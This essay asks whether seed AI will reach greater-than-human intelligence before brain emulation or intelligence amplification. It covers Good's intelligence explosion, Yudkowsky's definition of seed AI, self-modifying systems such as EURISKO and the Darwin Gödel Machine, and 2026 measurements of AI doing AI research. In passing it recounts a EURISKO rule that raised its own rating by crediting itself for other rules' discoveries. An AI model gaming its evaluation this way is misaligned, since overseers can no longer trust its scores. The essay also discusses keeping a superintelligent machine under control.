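# Seed AI as a route to a Singularity: would it arrive before brain emulation or intelligence amplification?

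## Three routes to greater-than-human intelligence

The Singularity is a hypothetical point in history at which greater-than-human intelligence emerges and drives change that people can no longer foresee or steer. Writers mostly discuss three routes to it. Engineers might build a seed AI, an artificial intelligence that can improve its own design well enough to keep improving without them. Neuroscientists might scan a human brain and reproduce its thinking on a computer. Living people might also become smarter through genetics, medicine, implants or better tools. Some people have long claimed that seed AI will get there first. People who argue about this claim can mean quite different things by "AI", "Singularity" and especially "first", so these terms need to be clarified before the claim can be judged.

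### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good gave the idea of runaway intelligence its standard form. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, began from the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. His argument runs in four steps:

1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever.
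2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. Those machines could do the same in turn, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

A machine that outdoes every human designer might still be unable to design something smarter than itself, so the move from the second step to the third needs a further argument. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) supplies one in *The Singularity*. In his reconstruction, a machine smarter than people can design something smarter than anything people can design. Since people designed the machine, it can design something smarter than itself, and so can its successor.

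The argument then depends mainly on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. He describes how this might fail, with a 10 per cent gain yielding only 5 per cent at the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Intelligence would then level off about 21 per cent above its starting point. If every generation gained the full 10 per cent, intelligence would be more than a hundred times its starting level after forty-nine generations. Chalmers concedes that such figures depend on the scale, and that the argument may not work on a logarithmic measure of intelligence. He also shows that the argument doesn't need a general notion of intelligence. It works for any ability, such as programming, as long as having more of it makes a system better at building systems that have still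 more.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Chalmers's quotation of the passage omits that proviso. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) included it in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, but objected that such a machine would not be anyone's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits. Vinge also quotes Good's forecast that an ultraintelligent machine would probably appear within the twentieth century. The date was wrong, but Good's guess that the machine would incorporate vast artificial neural circuitry has held up better.

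An intelligence explosion is a series of improvements in which more capable minds design still more capable ones. These minds need not be machines. The definition also covers a person with an improved brain who works out how to improve brains further.

### The routes, and how two authors sorted them

Vinge listed four ways superhuman intelligence might arise. Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Large computer networks and their users might do so together, as a single entity. Interfaces between people and computers might become so intimate that the users would reasonably count as superhuman. Biologists might find ways to improve the natural human intellect. The first three depend largely on better hardware, and Vinge concluded from the steady trend in hardware that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

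The physicist John von Neumann had earlier spoken of technological progress approaching a "singularity", apparently with ordinary progress in mind. Vinge considered the superhuman mind essential to the Singularity, and without it he expected only a glut of technical riches. Chalmers uses the word for the intelligence explosion itself. A Singularity in Vinge's sense might occur without an explosion, if the superhuman mind could not design a better one. An explosion that began with a machine of fairly low intelligence would be under way for some time before a Singularity occurred.

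The philosopher Nick Bostrom later divided the field into five routes. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, part of an online study guide to his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, lists them as artificial intelligence, whole brain emulation, biological cognition, brain-computer interfaces, and networks and organizations. Emulation has its own entry here, whereas Vinge's list has only "computers". It is worth separating because, as Bostrom says in The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, emulation would require very sophisticated technology but no deep new theory, while building a mind from first principles requires working out what makes a mind intelligent. His other three routes all make living people more capable, singly or together, so they can be grouped as intelligence amplification, which leaves artificial intelligence, emulation and amplification as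 the three routes.

De novo AI is AI that engineers design or train rather than copy from a scanned brain. An example is a neural network trained on text and program code until it can do a programmer's job. AI that borrows a few principles from neuroscience, which Bostrom calls neuromorphic AI, also counts. Seed AI is a kind of de novo AI, and so is most of what people mean by human-level AI. A survey that Bostrom cites defines human-level AI as a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. A seed AI might fall well short of that standard and still be good at improving AI.

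Whole brain emulation means a computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to reproduce its thinking. In the procedure that The Conversation describes, technicians would freeze the brain or vitrify it (turn it into a glass-like solid), cut it into thin slices and feed the slices through an array of microscopes. Software would then map the connections between the neurons. The technicians would combine this map with models of how each type of neuron behaves and run the result on a powerful enough computer. Bostrom thinks that a distorted, only roughly human emulation would probably come before a faithful one.

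Intelligence amplification is raising the ability of living humans by genetic, medical, implanted or external means. An example would be a drug or an implant that let a mathematician hold twenty steps of a proof in mind at once. Chalmers would class a person with an implant, or one who thinks with sufficiently advanced external tools, as partly artificial and so as a kind of AI. That convention is unhelpful for comparing routes because it would credit AI with some of amplification's successes, so this report counts people with implants under amplification.

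### What "first" means

If all three routes eventually succeed, which one came first will depend on what counts as arrival. Arrival could mean a route's first working prototype, the day its products surpass the best human minds, or the day those products begin to speed up the route's own development.

By the prototype test, intelligence amplification arrived first, long ago. Vinge remarked in 1993 that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get the maximum score on any written intelligence test in existence. But nobody thinks the Singularity happened in 1993, so the prototype test is not much use.

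Surpassing the best human minds is closer to what the phrase "greater-than-human intelligence" suggests, but emulation could fail this test. A perfect emulation of an average person has average intelligence, and Chalmers points out that, past a certain point, emulating brains better does not produce cleverer ones. Faster hardware would make the copy think faster, but whether speed alone counts as greater intelligence is a matter of definition, and Chalmers stipulates that it does not. Vinge calls a speeded-up human mind "weak superhumanity" and suspects that the stronger kind matters more, since a dog's mind running for a thousand subjective years would probably not arrive at a single human insight. Yet a thousand emulated neuroscientists working at a hundred times human speed could transform brain research without any of them being brighter than the person whose brain was scanned. That possibility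 is most of the reason for including emulation among the routes, and this test does not account for it.

From here on, therefore, a route counts as having arrived when its own products begin to speed up its development. This definition changes the answer in at least two places. First, it favors seed AI, because self-improvement need not wait for human-level ability. Chalmers notes that a system far below human level overall could start the process if it could design a significantly better system, which could then do the same, and so on. He adds that humans are still the clearest example of a system able to amplify intelligence, and that lesser systems with this power may not exist. Under the surpassing test, a machine that started the process from below human level would not count as having arrived until much later.

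The self-acceleration test is demanding for amplification. Bostrom expects that smarter people would hasten the day when machines overtake them, because they would make faster progress in computer science. If a generation of enhanced scientists built a seed AI, seed AI would have arrived first, with amplification's help. Amplification arrives only if enhanced people also find better ways of enhancing people, faster than their unenhanced colleagues could.

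The test has no sharp cutoff. Vinge could already point to computer-aided design in 1993, and engineers had been using computers to design computers for years. A little help of this sort is ordinary technological progress. To pass the test, the contribution has to be large enough that each round of improvement brings the next one noticeably closer, with the route's products doing more of the work each time. It is harder to say how large that is in practice, and how to measure it, than to define the test.

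### Easier to build, or built sooner

"AI will come first" can mean that seed AI is easier, in that it takes less research and engineering than brain emulation or intelligence amplification, or that it will arrive sooner because more money and more people pursue it. If W is the work that remains on a route and e is the work people do on it each year, the route takes roughly W/e years. A route that needs three times as much work as its rival but receives thirty times the effort arrives in a tenth of the time, so the first route to arrive is not necessarily the easiest.

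The formula is crude because it assumes that effort converts into time at a fixed rate, and some steps can't be sped up. More money would not make a child with an altered genome grow up faster, for example. The formula also treats the routes as separate, although they overlap. Vinge expected work on AI and work on amplification to find applications in each other. Bostrom thinks that attempts at emulation would probably spill over into neuromorphic AI before they produced even a rough emulation, so money spent on one route may shorten another.

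Still, the distinction between ease and timing matters, because arguments about how brains and programs work bear on ease, while arguments about incentives bear on timing. Vinge held that amplification was very likely the easier route. He also held that the economic, military and artistic advantages of each advance in automation were so compelling that laws against it would merely ensure that someone else got there first. Both claims can be true. Governments and investors can also change how much effort goes into a route, but not its underlying difficulty.

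Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller asked several groups which research approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence, and let them choose more than one. According to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, whole brain emulation got 46 per cent among participants at conferences on artificial general intelligence and none among the hundred most-cited authors in AI. The gap is striking because the groups' other answers were so similar. It may reflect a judgement about difficulty, or only what each group thinks about most, so it is weak evidence about difficulty and rather better evidence about where the attention of leading AI researchers lay.

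### Why the order matters

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggests that people's fate could come to depend on a machine superintelligence, much as the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas. He notes that people, unlike gorillas, have the advantage of making the first move. If one route is the first to accelerate its own progress and then pulls ahead of the others, its products may determine much of what happens before any rival appears, and the outcome would reflect the goals and limits that their makers gave them or failed to give them. Bostrom therefore wants the builders of the first seed AI to understand what they are making, ideally well enough to prove theorems about how it will behave as it grows. He considers methods that rely on sheer computing power undesirable because they could succeed without that understanding.

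He would prefer that enhanced humans came first. He thinks smarter people would bring machine superintelligence sooner, but that having a more competent generation oversee the transition would be worth the lost time. Vinge had hoped to reach a similar conclusion but could not. He thought that amplifying individuals might create what one of his reviewers called a rather sinister elite, and that humans carry millions of years of evolved competitiveness. He thought a mind built from scratch might turn out to be more benign than an amplified human.

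The importance of which route comes first depends on the size of its lead. In a slow intelligence explosion, the other routes would have time to catch up, so being first by a year or two might matter little. The routes also tend to lead into one another. Chalmers suspects that enhancement that keeps a biological core would be at best a first stage, and he expects brain emulation to help researchers find a more extendible method. If he is right, machine minds well beyond the human level will eventually arrive whichever route comes first, but the order will determine who builds them and how well the builders understand what they are doing.

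## What counts as a seed AI, and how close current systems are

The term "seed AI" comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who became a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. In *Re: AI*, a message to a mailing list, Yudkowsky (1999) claimed the term as his own and described a program that "understands its own source code" and can rewrite that code and its architecture. He expected the program to redesign itself to be more intelligent, use that intelligence to redesign itself again, and continue until it reached the limits of its hardware or could invent nanotechnology.

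### Yudkowsky's definition

*Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002; published in a book in 2007) gives the fullest account of seed AI. It defines a seed AI as "an AI designed for self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement". Self-understanding means the system can connect a piece of its own code with what that piece contributes to its thinking. Self-modification means it can use this knowledge to change itself. Recursive self-improvement means some of the changes make it better at finding further changes.

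Yudkowsky defines recursion by separating the improver from the material it works on. Human culture has grown at an accelerating rate because knowledge makes it easier to acquire more knowledge, but human brains have stayed roughly the same. He calls this weak self-improvement. In strong self-improvement, changes to the material also make the improver more intelligent. A seed AI is supposed to improve itself in this strong sense.

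The 1999 message described something a program can already do, whereas the 2002 definition says only what the program is designed for. A system could therefore be a seed AI for years before it made a useful change to itself. Yudkowsky expected a long apprenticeship of this kind, and he divided it into four stages according to how much of the improvement comes from the AI:

1. The AI does no more than an optimizing compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster without changing what they do.
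2. The AI improves a handful of its components, but too little to speed up the programmers' work noticeably.
3. The AI does a significant share of the work, while overall progress still depends almost entirely on the programmers' creativity.
4. The AI and the programmers make the same kinds of improvement, but the programmers are better at it or have more time for it.

After that the AI would match and then overtake its programmers, and at some point progress could continue without them. Later writers made that last point part of the definition. The entry on the term at LessWrong, an online forum where Yudkowsky's ideas circulated, requires a seed AI to rewrite its own code recursively "without human intervention". The claim that seed AI will start a Singularity relies on this stricter sense, because only such a system could leave its makers behind.

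### Why a seed might start below human level

Chalmers allowed that a system far below human level overall might start the process. Its makers would need to give it only the ability to improve AI, and it would pick up other abilities, such as running a company or writing a novel, as it improved.

Yudkowsky gives several reasons to expect a machine to be especially good at programming. Programs don't get bored or lose their place. Computer chips carry out billions of steps a second, one after another, while neurons fire at most about 200 times a second. Programming is so recent that evolution has given people no special aptitude for it, and Yudkowsky compares a human programmer to a blind painter. An AI that perceived code as directly as people perceive shapes might become a better programmer than its makers long before it matched them overall. Compilers had already taken over the lowest level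 of programming, partly because they do more work on each line than a person would bother to do.

Yudkowsky thought that self-improvement yields nothing until a system has some general intelligence, however feeble, and that recursive self-improvement is therefore "not a cheap way to achieve AI". He thought a weaker system could understand only smaller parts of itself, so a young seed AI would have to work on small components for which its programmers had supplied simple, clear-cut measures of success. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) advises designers of safe AI to allow, as a safety margin, for a self-modifying system that begins an open-ended build-up without any general intelligence. It advises cautious forecasters to assume instead that the process needs nearly human intelligence.

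However, improving AI may not be a separate skill. A researcher has to choose a question, guess which experiment would settle it, notice when a result is too good to be true, and give up a favorite idea when the evidence contradicts it. These abilities are a large part of what people mean by general intelligence. If improving AI requires nearly all of them, a machine that can do it is already close to human level, and building a seed AI saves very little work.

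Nobody knows where the threshold lies. Von Neumann thought that machines below a critical level of complexity could only build machines simpler than themselves, while machines above it could build more complex ones. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, revive the idea for today's AI, but they have no way to measure this complexity. The idea also doesn't tie the critical level to human ability. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, guesses that the minimum is about human level but does not exclude a lower one.

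Yampolskiy also gives a reason why human-level intelligence might not be enough. People have access to their own source code, DNA, but still cannot work out how it produces their intelligence. The simplest system capable of improving itself might likewise be too complex for that system to understand, just as a squirrel cannot understand a squirrel's brain. He calls this the Munchausen obstacle, after the baron who pulled himself out of a swamp by his own hair.

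This obstacle is less serious for trained neural networks than for programs written by hand. Engineers don't know what most of a language model's billions of internal numbers do, but they still make the next model better by changing the training program, the data or the amount of computing, all of which they understand fairly well. An AI could do the same. The worry about general intelligence remains, and the only way to settle it is to see how much AI research a system can do while it is still worse than people at other things.

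### Improvement that falls short

Ordinary machine learning does not make a seed AI. A spam filter improves as it is trained on more mail, but the algorithm that adjusts it stays the same, so the filter gets no better at learning. Automated tuning, in which a program searches for better settings or a better layout for another program, has the same limitation. Yampolskiy gives the example of a compiler that optimizes its own code. Each pass makes the compiler faster but adds no new optimization techniques. The first pass might make it 20 per cent faster and the second 3 per cent, and after a few more the gains would fall to zero.

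A system that acquires better tools is harder to classify. Yampolskiy excludes a system that merely adds memory or processors, since it gets more done without getting better at improving itself. Inventing a faster kind of memory would count. An AI agent that writes itself a better program for searching through code falls somewhere between the two. In practice, it counts if the agent then finds its next improvement more easily than it found this one.

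When a laboratory's AIs help build their successors, it is unclear whether this counts as self-improvement, because the model that helps does not change and its successor is a different model. Yampolskiy suggests that this need not matter, since a self-improving system can be understood as one that creates a different system better at the same goals. The more important question is who does the designing. He calls improvement by a team of people and AIs "indirect", and hesitates to call present teams self-improving because their scientists remain unenhanced. A company can therefore get faster at building AI every year without having a seed AI.

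### EURISKO, the Gödel machine and a self-modifying coding agent

The computer scientist Douglas Lenat built a program called EURISKO around 1980. It stored its heuristics, or rules of thumb such as "look at extreme cases", in the same form as the facts they applied to, so the rules could rewrite one another. EURISKO designed the fleets that won Lenat a national war-game tournament in 1981 and 1982. But Lenat supervised the program throughout, checking its results and removing rules that had gone wrong, including one that had earned a high rating by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule found something useful.

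Yudkowsky thinks EURISKO's results were significant and unprecedented, though he notes that they were controversial and that the accounts may have been mildly exaggerated. Lenat did not release the code, other researchers rarely reused the design, and Lenat's next project, Cyc, apparently did not use it either. EURISKO could modify itself, and a few of its modifications improved the way it made others, but it did not show that this process could continue without Lenat.

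Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design from the 2000s, replaces the human judge with mathematical proof. The machine runs a problem-solving program alongside a search for proofs. It starts with axioms that describe its hardware, code, environment and utility function, which measures how well it is doing. It may rewrite any of its code, including the part that searches for proofs, but only after proving that switching now has higher expected utility than keeping the current code and continuing to search. Because this comparison includes the option of waiting for a better rewrite, Schmidhuber proved that any rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal, given its axioms and utility function.

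The Gödel machine fits the definition of a seed AI better than anything engineers have built. Its starting program can be as unintelligent as one likes, so it is at least logically possible for a seed AI to begin with very low intelligence. But the Gödel machine remains a theoretical design, and Yampolskiy groups it with methods that search through all possible programs and are not feasible in practice. It also has to prove that a change to itself is useful before making it, and such proofs are rarely available for learning systems. Researchers have to test a new training method to find out whether it works.

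Recent self-modifying programs therefore use tests in place of proofs. Researchers at the University of British Columbia and the company Sakana AI introduced the Darwin Gödel Machine in 2025. It starts with a single coding agent, which is a language model plus the program that gives it tools and instructions. The agent modifies its own program, and the new version attempts a set of coding problems. The system adds versions that still work to an archive, from which it picks the parents of the next round. Versions that score poorly can stay in the archive too, in case their descendants do better.

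The developers report that their best agent's score rose from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench, a collection of real software faults to repair, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. The gains were smaller when a fixed agent made all the modifications, which suggests that some of the improvement was recursive. However, the system improved only the program around the language model. The model itself and the procedure for running the archive never changed. Zhang and colleagues point out that the system also depended throughout on outside benchmarks and human-designed criteria.

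All three cases needed a way to tell which changes were improvements, whether Lenat's judgment, a proof or a benchmark. Language models have so far been bad at judging this themselves. Zhang and colleagues review studies in which models criticize and revise their own answers, and find that the gains usually stop after a few rounds and that, without outside feedback, the revised answers are often worse. They conclude that no deployed system has convincingly achieved strong self-improvement.

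### What the laboratories measured in 2026

AI companies now use AI throughout their own research. Some observers see this as a sign that fully automated research is on the way, while others see it as a mundane extension of existing software tools, according to *When AI Builds AI*. The report came out of an expert workshop held in July 2025 by CSET, a policy institute at Georgetown University. Most of the figures on how much AI companies use AI in their research come from the companies themselves.

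Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an index of how much of its AI research Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the scale behind the index, which was developed by the research institute Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, the AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led less than 1 per cent of the work in February 2026 and 26 per cent in August. By August, more than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

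IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the rating method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 research tasks from its internal records for July 2026, including Slack messages, and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels. Anthropic is therefore assessing its own work, using Claude to grade Claude's contribution. A rise from under 1 to 26 per cent is probably too large to come from lenient grading alone, but the exact figure deserves little weight until someone outside the company repeats the exercise. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that the company plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal data and systems comparable to that of its own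 employees.

Even if the figure is right, it does not measure how much faster the research goes. If the 26 per cent refers to working time, Claude's share now takes no time and everything else takes as long as before, the research would go 1/(1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times as fast. Work that only people can do limits the gain, a principle that computer scientists call Amdahl's law. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic has already reached this limit, because Claude produces code so quickly that the people who review it have become the bottleneck.

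OpenAI uses a different standard, the "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that, under human direction, completes well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the research priorities. In *Research acceleration*, a September 2026 post, OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had built one. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) adds that, also by OpenAI's own figures, people had to intervene in over half of the successful agent tasks of four to eight hours. A system that needs help that often can still save a great deal of time, but it cannot run a research project by itself.

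Anthropic has also reported that, by its own assessment, it found no sustained twofold acceleration of its progress. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has questioned Anthropic's reasoning about such matters in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines the company's February 2026 risk report on models up to Claude Opus 4.6. METR cited research showing that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers from the kind of staff survey Anthropic had used. It also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

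METR's more recent estimate is higher. From August to October 2026, its staff worked inside Anthropic, using internal data, test scores for unreleased models and interviews. According to a summary by Globaia, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. METR attributes about 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI, with substantial uncertainty, and rules out faster growth in training compute as a cause. Taken at face value, these estimates imply that AI alone has made the pace of improvement about 1.8 times as fast.

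This need not contradict Anthropic's finding. METR's range extends well below two, its estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and a pace reached in one quarter is not yet sustained. METR's estimate deserves more weight than Anthropic's because it comes from outsiders with access to internal data, although the summary is second-hand. According to the same summary, the acceleration comes mainly from AI helping researchers, so it is not evidence that AI could continue the work without them.

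### Whether agents can do the research themselves

AI agents do best when a program can score their work. For instance, they have beaten human experts at speeding up the training of small language models and at using weaker models to train stronger ones. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) examines how they do without such a score. AI-written papers passed peer review in 2025, but reviewing at AI conferences is erratic. An experiment in which two committees reviewed the same papers at one large conference found that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second try. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the successes.

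Kirgis and colleagues instead took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect a change in the character of the data fed to a certain kind of model. For each question, they gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 six days, $3,000 worth of access to the model, additional computing for experiments and unrestricted use of the web. The original authors then graded the agent's papers from 1 to 6, as if reviewing them for the conference.

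The authors rejected both papers. The personas paper got a 2 and the other a 1. The agents had done all the engineering without human help, except for one software fault that the researchers had to fix. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made a prediction on this point had expected the agents to get stuck on errors. The authors noted that the agents' early hypotheses resembled the authors' own.

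The agents failed at the next stage. They tested their most ambitious ideas on small or artificial datasets, got negative results and dropped the ideas within ten hours. The personas agent had set aside 42 hours for exploration but settled on a method after five. One author called the step from a few failed tests to a general conclusion "a huge leap". The agents also had AI reviewers read their drafts. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds, and the agents responded by adding caveats rather than rethinking the research. Both runs ended with more than half of the model budget unspent.

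Two papers are a small sample, and the graders had already answered the questions in their own way and knew that an AI had written what they were reading. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software, and nearly all the same failures appeared. They have not yet tested newer models such as Claude Opus 5. The result describes models of mid-2026 and could soon be out of date if progress continues at the pace of the past two years.

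An AI reviewer that could reliably tell good research from bad could supply the score that open-ended research now lacks, and developers could use that score to train better agents. The AI reviewers identified many of the faults that the human experts found, although they buried the serious ones among trivial ones. Kirgis and colleagues cannot say whether these reviewers are good enough, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

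### Which parts of the definition are met

No system described so far is a seed AI in the strict sense, though several meet part of the definition. Current systems come closest to meeting the requirement for self-modification. Coding agents can rewrite the programs that control them, and by Anthropic's own count Claude writes over 80 per cent of the code the company adds to its products and research systems. But models do not freely rewrite their own weights (the internal numbers that hold most of their ability), and people decide which changes go into the next model.

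Current systems are weaker at understanding themselves. An agent can read and explain the code that trains a model, as an engineer can, but Zhang and colleagues find no evidence that language models can form a complete working description of themselves. They consider this a likely requirement for fully autonomous self-improvement. But engineers have made great progress without such a description of the models they build, so lacking one may not hold back human or AI researchers for long.

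Recursive self-improvement already happens in the laboratory as a whole, with people and AI working together. Each generation of Claude does more of the work of building the next, and METR estimates that the work now goes faster as a result. But the AI cannot continue the process without human designers. Anthropic found no task in its research that Claude carries out fully autonomously, OpenAI's staff still choose what its system works on, and the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested could not tell when a line of research was worth pursuing. This is the third stage on Yudkowsky's scale, in which the AI does much of the work and people supply most of the ideas. Some kinds of engineering may already be at the fourth.

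The below-human threshold therefore seems partly right. AI systems became useful for improving AI while still well below human level in other respects, and they did so first on small problems with clear measures of success, as Yudkowsky had predicted. The parts of research they cannot yet do seem to need general intelligence. How much this matters depends on how AI progress happens. If most of it comes from raising well-defined scores, agents could take over nearly all the work without ever learning to choose a good research question. If it depends on new ideas, a seed AI may have to be about as good a scientist as the people who build it. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much frontier work is of each kind.

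## The argument that building an AI is easier than upgrading a human mind

Yudkowsky (2006) thought it implausible that people would upgrade emulated human minds far beyond human intelligence before building an AI, because anyone who could make a sane, upgraded emulation could have built an AI sooner. He was considering a plan, in a draft of *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, to scan people into computers neuron by neuron and upgrade the copies slowly and carefully before anyone built an AI. The plan is an extreme version of the idea that, if improving AI takes most of the abilities of a good scientist, it might be easier to start with a scientist and make her smarter.

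The printed chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, eds., 2008) omits the passage and keeps only a short warning that enhancing people is not necessarily easier or safer than building a safe AI. Yudkowsky adds that if one is naturally much easier, people may be unable to reverse the order in which the two arrive.

### The premises

The argument in the draft has five premises:

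1. A faithful simulation of a brain takes far more computing power than the brain itself embodies, because the computer has to reproduce every accident of biology that affects how the brain processes information.
2. Before scanners can capture a brain in enough detail to run it, they will have produced very detailed pictures of working neural circuits for some years, and researchers will have done their best to understand them.
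3. To make the scanned mind more intelligent, engineers have to understand in excellent detail what the brain's high-level functions are and how they contribute to intelligence.
4. Natural selection did not design the human brain for modification. Its parts work within narrow limits, so an enhanced mind may not stay sane.
5. Anyone with enough computing power and knowledge to overcome all these obstacles has more than enough of both to build an AI.

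It follows that someone will build an AI before anyone makes an upgraded emulation.

Yudkowsky also thought the most probable way to scan a brain neuron by neuron was molecular nanotechnology, machinery that builds things molecule by molecule. The same machinery could probably make a desktop computer with more processing power than all living human brains combined. In a footnote, he acknowledged the computer scientist Ralph Merkle's suggestion that ordinary improvements in electron microscopes might be enough for the scan.

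### The 747 and the bird

Yudkowsky compares building an AI to building a Boeing 747 from scratch, and upgrading a human mind to modifying a bird until it performs like a 747. He thinks the first is hard but easier than the second. A Korean translation of the draft, *전세계적 위험에 인공지능이 미칠 수 있는 긍정적•부정적 영향*, lists what modifying the bird involves. Engineers would have to alter an existing bird's design in stages, each of them viable, until the bird was the size of a 747 and could fly as fast as one. They would then have to put a living bird through the whole series of changes without killing or hurting it.

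He does not rule this out, but he says it would be easier to build the 747 first and then use it, metaphorically, to upgrade the bird. Engineers who started with a bird would still have to learn aerodynamics, because they could not enlarge a wing successfully without knowing how it keeps the bird in the air.

The history of aviation supports much of this. A machine that flew like a bird would have to reproduce everything a bird's wings do in taking off, turning, hovering and landing, and let a pilot control it all. Invention & Technology's *An Airplane Is Not A Bird* considers such a machine unlikely ever to be a practical way to carry people. Designers succeeded with an engine that turns a shaft and a propeller, which have almost no equivalent in biology. But the Wright brothers did get the idea of steering by twisting their aircraft's wings from watching birds. AI researchers who take a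 principle or two from neuroscience are doing something similar, which is much easier than upgrading a whole human mind.

The comparison is less apt for an emulation that nobody tries to improve. No bird is large or fast enough for an airline to use, but a laboratory that wants more research done can use an unmodified copy of an ordinary scientist's brain. The comparison also assumes that intelligence, like flight, has a body of theory that people can learn and apply to a new design. That was an open question in 2006.

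### How well the premises hold up

Simulation takes extra computation. A program that imitates a pocket calculator transistor by transistor needs a great many operations to add two numbers, while a program written for addition needs about one. A brain's biology is much messier than a calculator's circuits, and an AI does not need to reproduce it.

But this compares the computing needed to run an emulation with the computing needed to run an AI, and leaves out what it takes to create the AI. A scan supplies the emulation's program, whereas engineers have to write or train the AI's. By a common rule of thumb, a language model performs about two operations per parameter (one of its internal numbers) to produce a token (a word or part of a word), and about six per parameter to learn from a token during training. Training a model on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes as much computing as producing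 30 trillion, which would take a single copy about 19,000 years at fifty tokens a second. A computer that can run one emulated brain may therefore be far too small to train an AI.

Nanotechnological computers would remove this difficulty, since they would supply more than enough computing power for both. But if Merkle is right about microscopes, emulation could arrive without such computers. The method of freezing and slicing a brain that The Conversation describes relies on microscopes and would not provide the extra computing power.

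Years of better pictures may not bring an understanding of the brain, though the premise about scanning assumes they will. Slices of a dead brain show which neurons connect, but not what the neurons were doing. Biologists have had a wiring diagram of a roundworm's roughly 300 neurons since 1986 and still cannot fully explain how those neurons produce the worm's behavior.

The argument requires only a partial explanation, as long as researchers learn enough from parts of the brain to build an AI before they can copy the whole. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *We have to upgrade* suggests that researchers might work out the algorithm that cortical columns use (small groups of neurons that recur throughout the brain's outer layer) and base an AI on it before anyone could emulate a particular person. A partial understanding could be very useful if a few general algorithms account for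 most of the brain's abilities, but if the brain is a collection of thousands of specialized mechanisms, researchers might have little they could use until they had copied nearly all of it.

The premises about upgrading seem better founded. Yudkowsky points out that changing the balance of neurotransmitters, the chemicals that carry signals between neurons, can trigger schizophrenia. Most large changes to a finely balanced system make it worse. However, engineers could save a copy of an emulation, try a change and restore the copy if the change failed, which they can't do with a living brain. Evolution improved brains by trial and error without understanding them, but it had millions of generations to do so. If emulations are conscious, every failed trial might also leave a mind in distress.

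Small improvements to a human mind are likely to be safer than large ones. People already vary widely in ability while remaining sane, so engineers might raise an average mind to the level of a very clever one by copying differences that occur naturally. Yudkowsky distinguishes this from taking a Nobel laureate beyond the human range, where there are no natural examples to copy.

The remaining premise is that the means of upgrading an emulation would be enough to build an AI. Someone who knew in detail how each function of the brain contributes to intelligence could probably write software that performed those functions without the biology. But a mechanic can tune an engine she could not have designed, and engineers might likewise be able to upgrade an emulation without knowing enough to build an AI. This becomes harder to believe as the upgrades become more ambitious, because the engineers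 would have to know more to make them.

### Fast copies and enhanced people

The premises about upgrading give good reason to expect AI before an upgraded emulation. They don't apply to an unmodified copy, which technicians could make without understanding the brain, as a scribe can copy a book in a language he can't read. The first unmodified emulation would also come before an upgraded one, possibly by many years, so the premises don't show whether AI would arrive before it.

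The order of arrival depends on unmodified copies, because many fast copies of ordinary neuroscientists could already speed up work on emulation.

Yudkowsky thought that AI would precede emulation of any kind. Without the premises about upgrading, that claim depends on how much computing power a simulation needs and what researchers learn from partial scans. Both are reasonable grounds, but each is weaker than the argument that nobody can improve a mind they do not understand.

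The draft also gives weaker support than it may appear to for the claim that AI comes before intelligence amplification. Yudkowsky lists four things people could do with only part of the technology needed to upload and upgrade someone. In the Korean text, these are improving a living brain in place (for instance, by adding neurons), connecting computers to brains in a useful way, connecting brains to one another, and building an AI. The first three are forms of amplification. The argument that AI needs less technology than an upgraded emulation applies equally to them, and it does not rank the four.

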